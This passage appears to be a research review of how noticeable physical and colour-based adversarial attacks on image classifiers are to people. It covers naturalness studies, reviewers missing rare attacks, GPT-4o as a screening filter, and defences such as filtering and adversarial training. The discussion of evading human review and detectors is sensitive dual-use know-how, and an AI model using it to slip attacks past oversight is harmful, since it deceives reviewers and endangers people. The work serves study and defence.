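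An object can also attract attention without arousing suspicion. *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of decorated car. People notice cars covered in bright anime characters, but take them for artistic expression. They also notice test cars in dizzying wraps, but the wrap makes it obvious that somebody is trying to hide the car's design. A rating of how unusual a car looks does not distinguish these two reactions.

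### Who had checked?

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 published attacks on physical objects. The developers of 20 of these attacks claimed that they looked natural or would escape notice. Developers made such claims for about a third of the attacks published before 2020 and about half of the later ones.

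Only five of the 20 had tested the claim on people. One more used automatic measures of colour difference and structural similarity. Li and colleagues list no check for the other 14 in their survey table, although they write in the main text that 11 had no experiment.

The five human studies also measured different things. For MeshAdv, a 2019 attack on 3D objects, participants only had to name the object, but a person can recognise a car and still wonder why it has purple blotches. Duan and colleagues asked whether AdvCam's photos were "natural and realistic". Participants in the DAS study named the object and scored its naturalness from 1 to 10. Participants compared patches with real images only in the studies of the 2021 naturalistic patches and of TnTs, a 2022 patch method.

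### The Physical Attack Naturalness dataset

Li and colleagues then ran a much larger study of their own, limited to cars. They used the CARLA simulator to make 2,688 pictures of a car with seven different appearances: plain, decorated with a harmless picture such as a cat or a smiley face, or covered with a pattern from one of five attacks. Three of the attacks (UPC, AdvCam and DAS) disguise the pattern as an ordinary picture, while MeshAdv and CAMOU do not. The team rendered each appearance in two places, by day and by night, from eight directions, four heights and three distances.

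The 126 participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 22. Each rated 320 pictures from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). A picture appeared for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the participant looked. The screen then went dark, and the participant pressed a key to give the rating.

The table gives the average rating for each appearance. The last column shows how often a classifier still labelled the car correctly, which the researchers measured separately.

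| Appearance of the car | Average rating | Classifier accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 3.93 | 77.3% |
| Harmless picture | 2.85 | 66.8% |
| MeshAdv | 2.77 | 38.3% |
| UPC | 2.48 | 41.7% |
| AdvCam | 2.44 | 40.8% |
| DAS | 2.30 | 35.9% |
| CAMOU | 2.13 | 41.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that all the attacks remain far less natural than the plain car, but participants seem to have marked cars down mainly for being decorated at all. Adding a harmless picture of a cat or a smiley face lowered the car's rating by 1.08 points, and the MeshAdv pattern scored only 0.08 points below that. The five attacks scored an average of 1.51 points below the plain car, and harmless decoration would account for about 70% of this drop.

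The adversarial part of the pattern still made it look less natural. UPC, AdvCam and DAS all imitate ordinary pictures, but they scored 0.37 to 0.55 points below the harmless ones. MeshAdv, which imitates nothing in particular, looked the most natural of the attacks, and only DAS lowered the classifier's accuracy more.

The ratings may not measure suspicion. The researchers told participants to judge whether the picture was "natural and beautiful", so an ugly car would score badly even if nobody found it suspicious. Participants also disagreed a lot. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings have little to do with the picture, was 0.22 at first. It rose to 0.34 after Li and colleagues removed the ratings that agreed least with the rest, but removing those ratings was bound to raise it.

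Averages are more reliable than single ratings. If ρ is the correlation for single ratings, the reliability of an average over k raters is:

$$R = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Each picture kept at least ten ratings. With k at 10, R is 3.4/4.06, or about 0.84, when ρ is 0.34, and about 0.74 when ρ is the original 0.22. Each average in the table also covers hundreds of pictures, so chance disagreement between raters is not a serious problem there.

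#### Surroundings and choice of picture

Distance, lighting and viewing angle all changed the ratings. Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and changing the viewing conditions alone could raise naturalness by up to 35%. The car's location (a crossroads or a car park) and the model the pattern was built to fool made no measurable difference.

UPC scored higher than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam scored higher at 10 metres and from some directions. A researcher who photographs two patterns from a single angle could therefore unintentionally report a misleading comparison. Li and colleagues propose a standard set of ten views for comparing patterns.

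The choice of picture also mattered, though less. A cat was the most natural of the pictures compared, and using it instead of UPC's bird, AdvCam's Pikachu or DAS's smiley face raised the ratings by 5% to 8%, or 0.1 to 0.2 points.

In a follow-up with 28 people, half chose which of two pictures would look more natural attached to a car, and the other half chose which looked more natural by itself. The first group favoured the cat, a dog and Pikachu, while the second favoured a flower, a bird and the cat. This is direct evidence that people judge a pattern together with the object it is on, which weakens studies that show the pattern alone.

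#### Where people looked

Participants gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated and when it rested more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker might make a pattern look more natural by steering people's eyes away from it. But an odd pattern could easily cause both the concentrated gaze and the low rating, and they did not test a pattern designed to steer gaze.

DAS was designed to escape human attention as well as the model's, but people's gaze on DAS cars did not differ from their gaze on cars with other attacks. This gives some reason to doubt that DAS draws less human attention than those attacks do.

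The researchers discarded 28% of the gaze data, partly because equipment failed and partly because some people had looked at too small an area for the recording to seem valid. The second exclusion may have changed the result, since the study measured how concentrated people's gaze was.

#### Can software replace the raters?

Li and colleagues also trained a network on the ratings and gaze data to score new patterns without recruiting people. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings on simulated pictures. The correlation fell to 0.55 for attacks missing from its training data, and to 0.43 for 504 real photos of a toy car carrying printed patterns. Structural similarity, the best of the existing measures they tried, reached 0.46 in the simulator and 0.36 on the toy car. The network is most useful for ranking familiar attacks, although people would most want scores for new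 ones.

### Patches shown without the shirt

Hu, Kung and colleagues ran two surveys on their dog patches, each with 24 people. In one, participants looked at three of the new patches and 12 older ones and voted for every patch that looked natural. The paper reports only some of the scores. Two of the new patches got votes from 67% and 75% of participants, compared with 8% for a garish 2019 patch and 50% for one from 2020.

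The other survey mixed six of the new patches with six real images. In the pair printed in the paper, all 24 people called the real photo of a dog natural, while 15 (62.5%) called the generated patch natural. With so few people, the true figure for that patch could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, but it is clearly lower than for the real photo. Hu, Kung and colleagues acknowledge the gap and attribute it to the image generators of the time, which newer ones have since surpassed.

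They also asked ten people to rank five patches made with different limits on the search. The stronger the attack, the less natural people found it. Other developers found the same trade-off when they added or removed naturalness terms.

These participants judged pictures of patches, not people wearing them, so their judgements may not show whether a wearer would look suspicious. A garish abstract print would fail a test of whether it looks like a natural image, though many shirts have prints like that. A distorted dog might score well on the same test and still draw attention to the person wearing it.

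### DiffSign: what does it say, and does it belong?

Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign's disguise by asking 121 participants whether there was a real sign in the image and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. The table shows the share who said yes to each question. FTE is a 2022 attack that, like SIB, adjusts individual pixels.

| Image | "A real sign" | "Likely in daily life" |
| --- | --- | --- |
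| Ordinary sign | 90% | not reported |
| NDD, with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| NDD, without the word "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| FTE | not reported | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

A good result on one question can hurt the result on the other. NDD's designs with the word "STOP" seemed the most ordinary, probably because most people took them for stop signs, which are ordinary. Among the designs that people did not read as signs, DiffSign's seemed much more ordinary than the rest. Ma and colleagues attribute this to familiar elements such as pandas, which made the designs look like street art.

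Even so, only 41% of participants thought DiffSign's images were likely to appear in daily life. The study has no comparable figure for harmless murals or advertisements, so it is unclear how bad this result is. If 45% of participants thought a real panda mural was likely to appear, DiffSign would blend in almost perfectly, but if 90% did, most people would find DiffSign strange.

The answers on sign recognition are easier to interpret because they can be compared with those for the ordinary sign and with the results of a further test on 100 people. In that test, Ma and colleagues removed one feature of a stop sign at a time. Without the word "STOP", people recognised only 19% of the designs, while the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images. Without the usual colour, the figures were 28% and 69%. When all the features were removed, people still called 16% of the designs stop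 signs. DiffSign's 21% is only five percentage points above that.

### UYE: people, then GPT-4o

Xie and colleagues wanted a car pattern that both detectors and people would overlook. Their method, UYE, begins with colours that match the surroundings and then adds the attack, using a network that predicts how natural people will find the result. They trained this network on 5,000 images, all scored by GPT-4o because ratings from volunteers are slow and costly to collect.

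To check whether GPT-4o was a fair substitute for human raters, the researchers had 20 volunteers score seven patterns for naturalness. A pattern that only matched the background scored highest, at 6.3. Two patterns based on ordinary-looking images followed at about 5.4 each, and CAMOU came last at 1.6. Without special instructions, GPT-4o's average scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with the volunteers'. Worked examples and a step-by-step procedure raised this to 0.93, but with only seven patterns, one or two can change the correlation a lot.

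Volunteers then compared UYE with other patterns. It scored 6.02, slightly below the 6.13 of a 2023 pattern called DAC and slightly above UPC's 5.83. DAS scored 2.55 and CAMOU 2.42. UPC, DAS and CAMOU came in the same order in the study by Li and colleagues, which is some evidence that people's rankings are consistent across studies.

The scores themselves are much less stable. Xie and colleagues used the same set-up for both rounds, but the two patterns that scored about 5.4 in the first round scored 3.65 and 3.50 in the second. Because scores can shift that much, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between UYE, DAC and UPC mean little.

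There is no volunteer score for the unpainted car, so we can't say how far UYE is from looking ordinary. GPT-4o gave the unpainted car 5.23, less than the 5.86 it gave UYE. It is more likely that GPT-4o gave higher scores for a good match with the background, or that UYE had learned to score well with GPT-4o, than that the camouflage made the car look more natural. The attack was built with a network trained on GPT-4o's scores. Li and colleagues found the opposite with people, who rated the plain car highest by a wide margin.

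### How far to trust these studies

Most of this evidence comes from researchers comparing their own attack with older ones, using patterns and views they had chosen. The study by Li and colleagues is a partial exception. Three of its authors had helped develop DAS, but DAS came fourth of the five attacks.

The lack of harmless controls is the more serious gap. An attack rated more natural than a garish rival may still look odd, and one rated less natural than a plain car may look no odder than any decorated car. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitates natural damage to traffic signs, at least used real signs for comparison, and it reports that 32 participants found its signs nearly as natural as the real ones. However, its statistical test shows only that the four kinds of image differed somewhere, and the claim needs an equivalence test. Also, 17 of the participants had a background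 in computer vision.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), whose attack changes the shape of a traffic cone instead of its colours, uses better controls. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk saw the adversarial cone, a normal cone and two cones with harmless damage. They judged whether each was a valid traffic cone and picked the one with the most anomalous shape. They found the adversarial cone no more suspicious than the normal one, and less suspicious than some of the damaged ones. The damaged cones are the relevant comparison because battered cones are common on roads.

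All of these participants were asked to judge images on a screen, which could bias the results in either direction. People looking for something odd will notice more than people whose attention is elsewhere. But someone who sees a real car can walk around it, compare it with other cars and look again, which participants could not do with a picture shown for 2.5 seconds.

### Drivers and passers-by

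Two studies of lane centring come closer to an everyday situation. This driver-assistance feature steers the car between the lane markings while the driver supervises. Both attacks rely on people ignoring something they can see on the road, though neither uses a pattern on a vehicle or a sign.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) disguises its attack as dirt on a road patch. The study asked 100 people with driving experience to imagine that lane centring was on, and showed them still frames of the car's approach, from 3 seconds to 1 second before it would have left its lane. At each frame, they said whether they would take over the steering. They were told that the survey was about road surfaces, with no mention of security. A clean road patch served as the control.

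Fewer than 25% of participants said they would take over at any point, even with the most visible version of the dirt. At 2.5 seconds or more, enough time for an average driver to react, the figure was below 20%. For the two fainter versions, it was below 15% at those times, about the same as for the clean patch. The study excluded anyone who wanted to take over on the unaltered road, so these figures leave out more nervous drivers.

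These answers are more useful than a naturalness score because they concern what people would do, but they do not show that the drivers found the patch normal. Someone may think a patch of road looks strange and still see no reason to grab the wheel, and *Dirty Road Can Attack* suggests that the public does not know dirty road patches can be dangerous.

The other study, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), tested an attack in which sunlight falls through slots in a canopy and makes bright stripes on the road, which the car detects as lane markings. Participants watched videos from a simulated drive and flagged anything abnormal. They missed the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road.

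In the control videos of a clear day without any attack, participants raised a false alarm in 14% of trials. With the stripes present, they flagged something in 20%. If they would have flagged something in 14% of trials anyway, they noticed the stripes in only about 7% of the remaining trials. This estimate is rough because a flag in an attack video counted only while the stripes were visible.

The simulated car moved at 8 to 10 km/h on a straight road with no traffic or pedestrians, which gave viewers more time and fewer distractions than most drivers have. But the viewers were not steering, could not crash and had no reason to care where the car went.

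There is even less evidence about passers-by. *Dirty Road Can Attack* argues that pedestrians would not report the dirty patch, because more than 75% of its participants would not have taken over driving even when the patch was 7 metres away, about as close as it would be to someone on the pavement. But those participants were deciding whether to steer a car, while a pedestrian can stop and look, and may see the patch every day. None of these studies recorded how people reacted when they saw a camouflaged car, shirt or sign in the street.

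## Would a human reviewer catch the attack?

A reviewer can catch an attack by comparing the model's answer with the picture. If a classifier labels a street sign "barbershop", anyone who sees the photo and the label together can tell that something went wrong, even if they take the stain on the sign for ordinary dirt. A reviewer can also look for evidence of tampering, such as odd colours or a warped background, without knowing the model's answer.

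Checking the model's answer is much easier than spotting tampering, because people can, by definition, still see what an adversarial example really shows. A reviewer will notice the wrong label whether the attack looks natural or garish. A natural look only helps against someone who is searching for tampering, which is what raters did in most studies of recoloured and restyled photos. But to check the answer, a reviewer has to see both it and the picture, and see them early enough to act.

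### Who looks, and when

Suppose a website uses a model to screen uploaded photos for banned content, and sends only flagged photos to human moderators. A moderator who opens a recoloured photo will see the banned content at once. But if the recolouring makes the model label the photo harmless, no moderator will open it unless the site also checks random samples or a user reports the post. If an attack instead gets a harmless photo flagged, a moderator will see the photo and can correct the mistake.

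A guard watching live surveillance footage will see a person in adversarial camouflage. But if the guard waits for the detection software to report a person, there will be no alert to check. Investigators can still find the person by watching the recording later. If they search it with the same software, they will probably miss the frames it missed the first time.

A driver supervising a partly automated car also checks the model's answer by comparing what the car does with what is on the road. The driver can see the stop sign but has little time to react. At 50 km/h, a driver who first sees the sign from 30 metres away reaches it in about 2.2 seconds, less than the 2.5 seconds that *Dirty Road Can Attack* allowed for a driver to react. In a car with no driver, nobody checks in time. A road inspector or a passer-by might notice the pattern earlier, but they would have to find the sign itself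 suspicious, since they don't know how any car's software reads it.

### Do attackers need to go unnoticed?

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that many realistic attackers gain nothing from making a change imperceptible. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. In the cases they considered, the attacker usually had to keep the content recognisable or produce something that looked ordinary. Sometimes there was nobody to hide the attempt from, as when a thief tries to fool the face recognition on a stolen phone.

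They also asked whether someone with a given goal would choose an adversarial example at all. A person who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

In two of the cases, a person eventually checks the machine's answer. In the first, a motorist alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. Staff may review the photos, and anyone fined by mistake can challenge the fine in court, so the main effect of the misreading is that a person looks at the photo. In the second, someone alters a cheque so that a machine reads too large an amount. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will see the mismatch, however natural the cheque looks.

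The reply is that a natural look matters where people do inspect things, and Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a restricted area where cameras search for the faces of banned people, while guards who don't know those faces watch for suspicious behaviour. A disguise there has to look like an ordinary, uncovered face, whereas without the guards the attacker could wear anything. If the guards instead check the system's answer by comparing each visitor with the matched photo, a disguise that fools only the software will fail.

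Gilmer and colleagues also concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. This matters most for objects that stay in place, and much less for a photo that only has to pass a filter once. Somebody will probably soon report a stop sign lying on the ground, because it is a problem for every driver, but drivers have less reason to complain about a stained sign they can still read.

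They mainly criticised research on norm-bounded attacks, and they list avoiding suspicion, the aim of adversarial camouflage, as one of the realistic requirements.

### Reviewers who are not expecting an attack

Studies of whether people notice altered photos mostly tested people under favourable conditions. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, raters knew to look for edits, and half the photos they saw came from an attack. The six experiments also excluded the judgements of 117 people who failed the practice test.

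A working reviewer usually has no such warning and sees few attacks, if any. They may also be looking for something else, such as violence, and have less time. At the raters' average pace of almost seven seconds per picture, one person would need about 1,900 hours to review a million photos. Gilmer and colleagues point out that noticing a change depends on how long people have to decide and whether they are motivated to find differences. Raters in the studies detected the edits easily, but a reviewer in ordinary work could still miss many of them.

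### How often people miss rare targets

In other kinds of visual search, people tend to miss more targets when prevalence, the share of pictures that contain a target, is low. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite the experiment that first showed this, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

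The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added the cases slowly, so that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read in that time showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, knowing that it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with the 30% that the 14 radiologists had missed in their normal work. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

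The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists should have cared more about patients who seemed real.

Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied much rarer targets with data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for banned items. The Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The paper itself, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, reports that as items became rarer, detection fell steadily with the logarithm of their frequency.

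| Search | Missed when more common | Missed when rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First laboratory experiment | 7% (prevalence 50%) | 30% (1%) |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 12% (50%) | 30% (about 1%) |
| Players of Airport Scanner | 8% (above 1%) | 73% (below 0.15%) |

If 100 photos in a million come from an attack, the prevalence is 0.01%, lower than in any of these rows.

Applying these results to adversarial images is an inference. The participants were looking for letters, tumours or weapons, most of them small objects among many others. A reviewer may notice a green face in the middle of a photo without searching for it. An edit confined to the background is more like the targets in these experiments.

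#### A higher threshold for saying yes

People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong evidence for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people demanded considerably more evidence, but there was no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

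A reviewer's threshold for reporting a photo can change how many altered photos they miss, even if their eyesight and skill stay the same. Suppose the reviewer's suspicion of each photo is a number that averages 0 for real photos and 2.5 for altered ones, and that both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who reports everything above 1.25 misses about 11% of altered photos and wrongly reports about 11% of real ones. If the reviewer raises the threshold to 2, false reports fall to about 2%, but misses rise to 31%.

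Laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every picture whether they had been right, and most reviewers rarely get such quick feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published.

In some tasks without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time along a gradual scale. As one category became rarer, people counted more borderline items as belonging to it. Judging whether a photo's colours look edited somewhat resembles this task, so a reviewer who rarely sees an attack might become more suspicious of ordinary photos.

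The misses may also have other causes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people often respond too quickly and can catch their mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer. This seems less likely to explain the radiologists' results, since they also had to mark where any cancer was. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had been on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. If that holds for photo review, reviewers could miss attacks because a long run of ordinary photos bores them.

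#### Can practice or a second reviewer help?

To train and test airport security staff, software already inserts occasional fake threats into X-ray images of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 102 students searching for a T among Ls. Adding 50 known targets with feedback to 250 ordinary searches helped the students find more of the real targets, with almost no increase in false alarms.

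The benefit depended on what the known targets looked like. In a second experiment, people searched for both T and O, and improved most on the letter that appeared more often among the known targets. A moderation team that practised on strongly recoloured photos might therefore not get much better at spotting a slightly deformed background.

Making reviewers more worried about misses can also lead them to raise more false alarms. Kunar and her colleagues told some participants, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in a set of mammograms. These participants missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they also reported more cancers that were not there.

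A second reviewer is most useful when the first one's mistakes are random. If each of two people independently misses 30% of attacks, both will miss 9%. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, but tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. A second look may therefore help more with an obvious recolouring that somebody overlooked than with an edit that is hard to see.

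### GPT-4o as a first filter

Human reviewers get bored, so a site could have a vision-language model inspect every photo and send the suspicious ones to people. Fazlija and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on all their real photos and 6,924 attacked ones. They gave it instructions based on those for the human raters and had it rate each picture separately on the same −2 to +2 scale.

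GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real photos a positive rating. The next table shows how often it flagged the attacked photos, meaning it gave them a negative rating.

| Attack | Flagged | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7% | −1.50 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 |
| Hue-and-saturation shift | 89.1% | −0.91 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 |

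GPT-4o caught most of the strong recolourings but missed seven in ten of AdvPP's images, which it rated on average as more likely real than modified. Human raters were also least sure about AdvPP's images, but on average rated them as more likely modified than real. A site that used GPT-4o to choose which images people review would therefore fail to send reviewers many of the images that most needed their attention.

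#### Why most alarms would be false

The results for Natural Color Fool look good enough for a useful filter, but the calculation changes when attacks are rare. If p is the share of photos that are attacked, h the share of attacks that the filter flags and f the share of real photos that it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged photos that are attacks is:

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a million photos include 100 attack images from Natural Color Fool. GPT-4o would flag about 95 of them, along with up to 4.2% of the 999,900 real photos, or about 42,000. At that upper rate, only about one in 445 flagged photos would be an attack. If the 100 attack images came from AdvPP instead, GPT-4o would flag about 29 of them, and about one in 1,430 flagged photos would be an attack.

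The 42,000 is an upper limit for photos like those in the test, because Fazlija and colleagues counted a neutral rating of a real photo as an error, and a site might let neutral photos through. Real uploads could produce more false alarms, however, because people often apply filters to the photos they share, and the test set had no photos with visible filters. A model could correctly recognise a filtered photo as edited, but treating it as an attack would still be a false alarm.

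For half of the flagged photos to be attacks, the filter could wrongly flag only about 95 of the 999,900 real photos, a rate of roughly 0.01%. A test on 2,966 real photos could not confirm a rate that low. Even if the filter made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms per million real photos.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might catch more attacks with fewer false alarms. Some recent detectors use vision-language models to measure how strongly an image matches many short texts, instead of asking whether it looks modified. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, train a small classifier on these matches and on how stable they are when the image changes slightly. They report strong results on attacks the detector was trained on and substantial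 success on others. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a detector that learns only from unaltered images and needs no knowledge of the attack or the victim model. This detector is meant to find subtle changes, so finding them would not show that it can tell an attack from a harmless colour filter.

#### Reviewing the flagged photos

People would still have to review the photos the filter flagged. At almost seven seconds each, 42,000 photos would take about 80 hours. About 0.2% of them would be attacks, more than 20 times the rate in the original million but still close to the range in which Airport Scanner players missed most targets.

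Reviewers would have an easier job if they also saw the classifier's label for each flagged photo. They could then check whether the label was right instead of looking for odd colours, and could pass a correctly labelled holiday photo with a filter on it without deciding whether anyone had edited it. A wrong label would not prove an attack, since classifiers also make ordinary mistakes, but the reviewer could correct it either way.

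## Which defences work against these attacks?

A human reviewer can correct a wrong label after the model produces it. Developers can also try to prevent the error by cleaning the picture before the model sees it or by training the model to cope with the attacker's changes. Many tests of these defences use pictures made to fool an undefended model. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker knows about the defence and designs the pictures to get past it.

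### Filters that remove fine noise

The defences that need the least computation are ordinary image filters. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. A median filter replaces each pixel's value with the middle value among its neighbours. A third reduces the number of colour levels, for example from 256 to 16.

A median filter can undo a change to a single pixel, but not the recolouring of a whole surface. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels on a grey wall all have the value 120. If an attack changes the centre pixel to 128, the median of the nine is still 120, so the filter restores the original value. If the attack repaints the wall and all nine pixels become 160, the median is 160 and the new colour stays. JPEG compression also preserves broad areas of colour, because a photo would look wrong without them.

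A developer can also use filters to detect attacks, by comparing the classifier's probabilities before and after filtering. A large difference suggests that the answer depended on fine noise. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tried this on pictures of private scenes from the Places365 photo collection, altered to fool ResNet-50. The filters caught 81% to 99% of pictures from four attacks that make small changes, but only 27% from the hue-and-saturation shift and 25% from ColorFool.

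Some of that 25% may have been flagged by chance. The researchers chose a threshold for each filter setting that would wrongly flag 5% of ordinary photos. They combined 14 settings, so the overall false-alarm rate was probably higher than 5%.

Bhattad and colleagues measured how many attacked pictures still misled ResNet-50 after filtering. Before filtering, all three attacks in the table succeeded at least 99% of the time.

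| Attack | JPEG, quality 75 | 16 colour levels | 32 colour levels | Median, 2 × 2 | Median, 3 × 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm-bounded, many small steps | 12.7% | 28.6% | 86.7% | 34.3% | 21.6% |
| cAdv, k = 4 | 42.6% | 38.4% | 69.7% | 34.3% | 40.8% |
| tAdv | 32.9% | 62.8% | 89.7% | 54.9% | 38.9% |

cAdv survives JPEG compression much better than the norm-bounded attack, but does no better against the small median filter and worse against the mildest reduction in colour levels. Smoothness isn't the only thing that helps an attack survive, either. tAdv adds fine texture, yet it survives every filter here better than the norm-bounded attack, perhaps because its changes form a regular pattern instead of speckle.

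None of these attacks was adaptive. An adaptive version of ColorFool would only have to filter each recoloured photo before showing it to the classifier, and keep trying new colours until the classifier got the filtered photo wrong.

### Why adversarial training can look strong or useless

Bhattad and colleagues also tested their pictures, all generated using an ordinary ResNet-50, on an adversarially trained ResNet-152. The cAdv pictures misled it in 10% to 19% of cases, about as rarely as they misled an ordinary ResNet-152 (7% to 17%). The low rate therefore reflects poor transfer between networks, and adversarial training gave no measurable protection against cAdv. It did seem to help against tAdv, which succeeded in 11% to 22% of cases on the ordinary network and 2% to 7% on the adversarially trained one.

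Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked a ResNet-110 CIFAR-10 classifier that had two defences: adversarial training on norm-bounded attacks, and a training loss meant to keep the network's internal responses to different classes apart. The defences cut the success rate of the norm-bounded attack from 96.9% to 50.0%. ColorFool still succeeded 99.9% of the time, and the success rate of the hue-and-saturation shift rose from 86.7% to 96.6%.

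The two experiments used different photos and attacks, but the attacker's access probably explains much of the gap. In the transfer test, each cAdv picture was tried once on a network that had not been used to make it. ColorFool could try up to 1,000 recolourings on the defended network itself and stop at the first mistake. A low transfer rate is useful evidence about an attacker who cannot query the model, but weak evidence about one who can. In the SCOOTER study, Natural Color Fool also attacked the robust ResNet-50 directly, and it succeeded on more than nine in ten photos.

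### Training on colour changes

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training, so a natural remedy is to include colour changes in it. Simply adding recoloured photos to the training data had already made VGG16 much more robust to the hue-and-saturation shift.

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the worst combinations they could find of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation changes, together with a norm-bounded change. Their attack follows the network's gradient to choose the size of each change. It can also search for the most damaging order. The order matters because, for example, removing a photo's colour first leaves little for a hue shift to alter.

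The table shows the accuracy of three ResNet-50s on ImageNet when the attack targets each network directly.

| Changes the attacker may make | Ordinary training | Norm-bounded training | Combined training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| All five colour, light and rotation changes | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
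| All five plus a norm-bounded change | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

Combined training was no more accurate than ordinary training against hue shifts alone, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered photos by 16 percentage points. It is worth using only if attackers are likely to combine several changes. Norm-bounded training did worse than no defence unless the attacker could also add a norm-bounded change.

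Norm-bounded training helps against ReColorAdv, which applies one colour rule to every pixel. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared several kinds of training on 100 ImageNet classes. In the last column, a photo counts as correct only if the network withstands all five attacks in the study, which included small shape distortions and changes to JPEG data.

| Training | Unaltered photos | ReColorAdv | Norm-bounded (max norm) | Worst of five attacks |
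| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Norm-bounded (max norm) | 81.7% | 37.5% | 55.7% | 0.5% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 32.5% |

ReColorAdv changes each colour only slightly, so its images are more like norm-bounded ones than images with a large hue shift are. This probably explains why norm-bounded training helped against ReColorAdv but not in the tests by Hsiung and colleagues.

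Training on ReColorAdv worked best against that attack and did not reduce accuracy on unaltered photos, but it gave the network almost no protection against other attacks. This defence therefore suits a developer who knows exactly which attack to expect.

Perceptual adversarial training is meant for developers who don't know. Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, it limits how different two pictures look, as estimated by a neural network:

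$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Here φ(x) is a long list of the network's internal responses to picture x, so two pictures are close if the network responds to them in nearly the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this distance with the judgments of people who saw an original and an attacked photo one after the other and said whether the two were the same. Across attacks and strengths, the average distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

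One defence trains the network on the most misleading pictures that a search can find within a fixed perceptual distance of the original photos. This gave some protection against all five attacks, although none of them was used in training, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered photos by 16.5 points. A stronger attack that searched directly within the perceptual limit cut the network's accuracy to 2.4%. The limit also covers only changes that are hard to see next to the original, so it excludes changes such as repainting a beige wall blue.

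#### Attacks that nobody trained on

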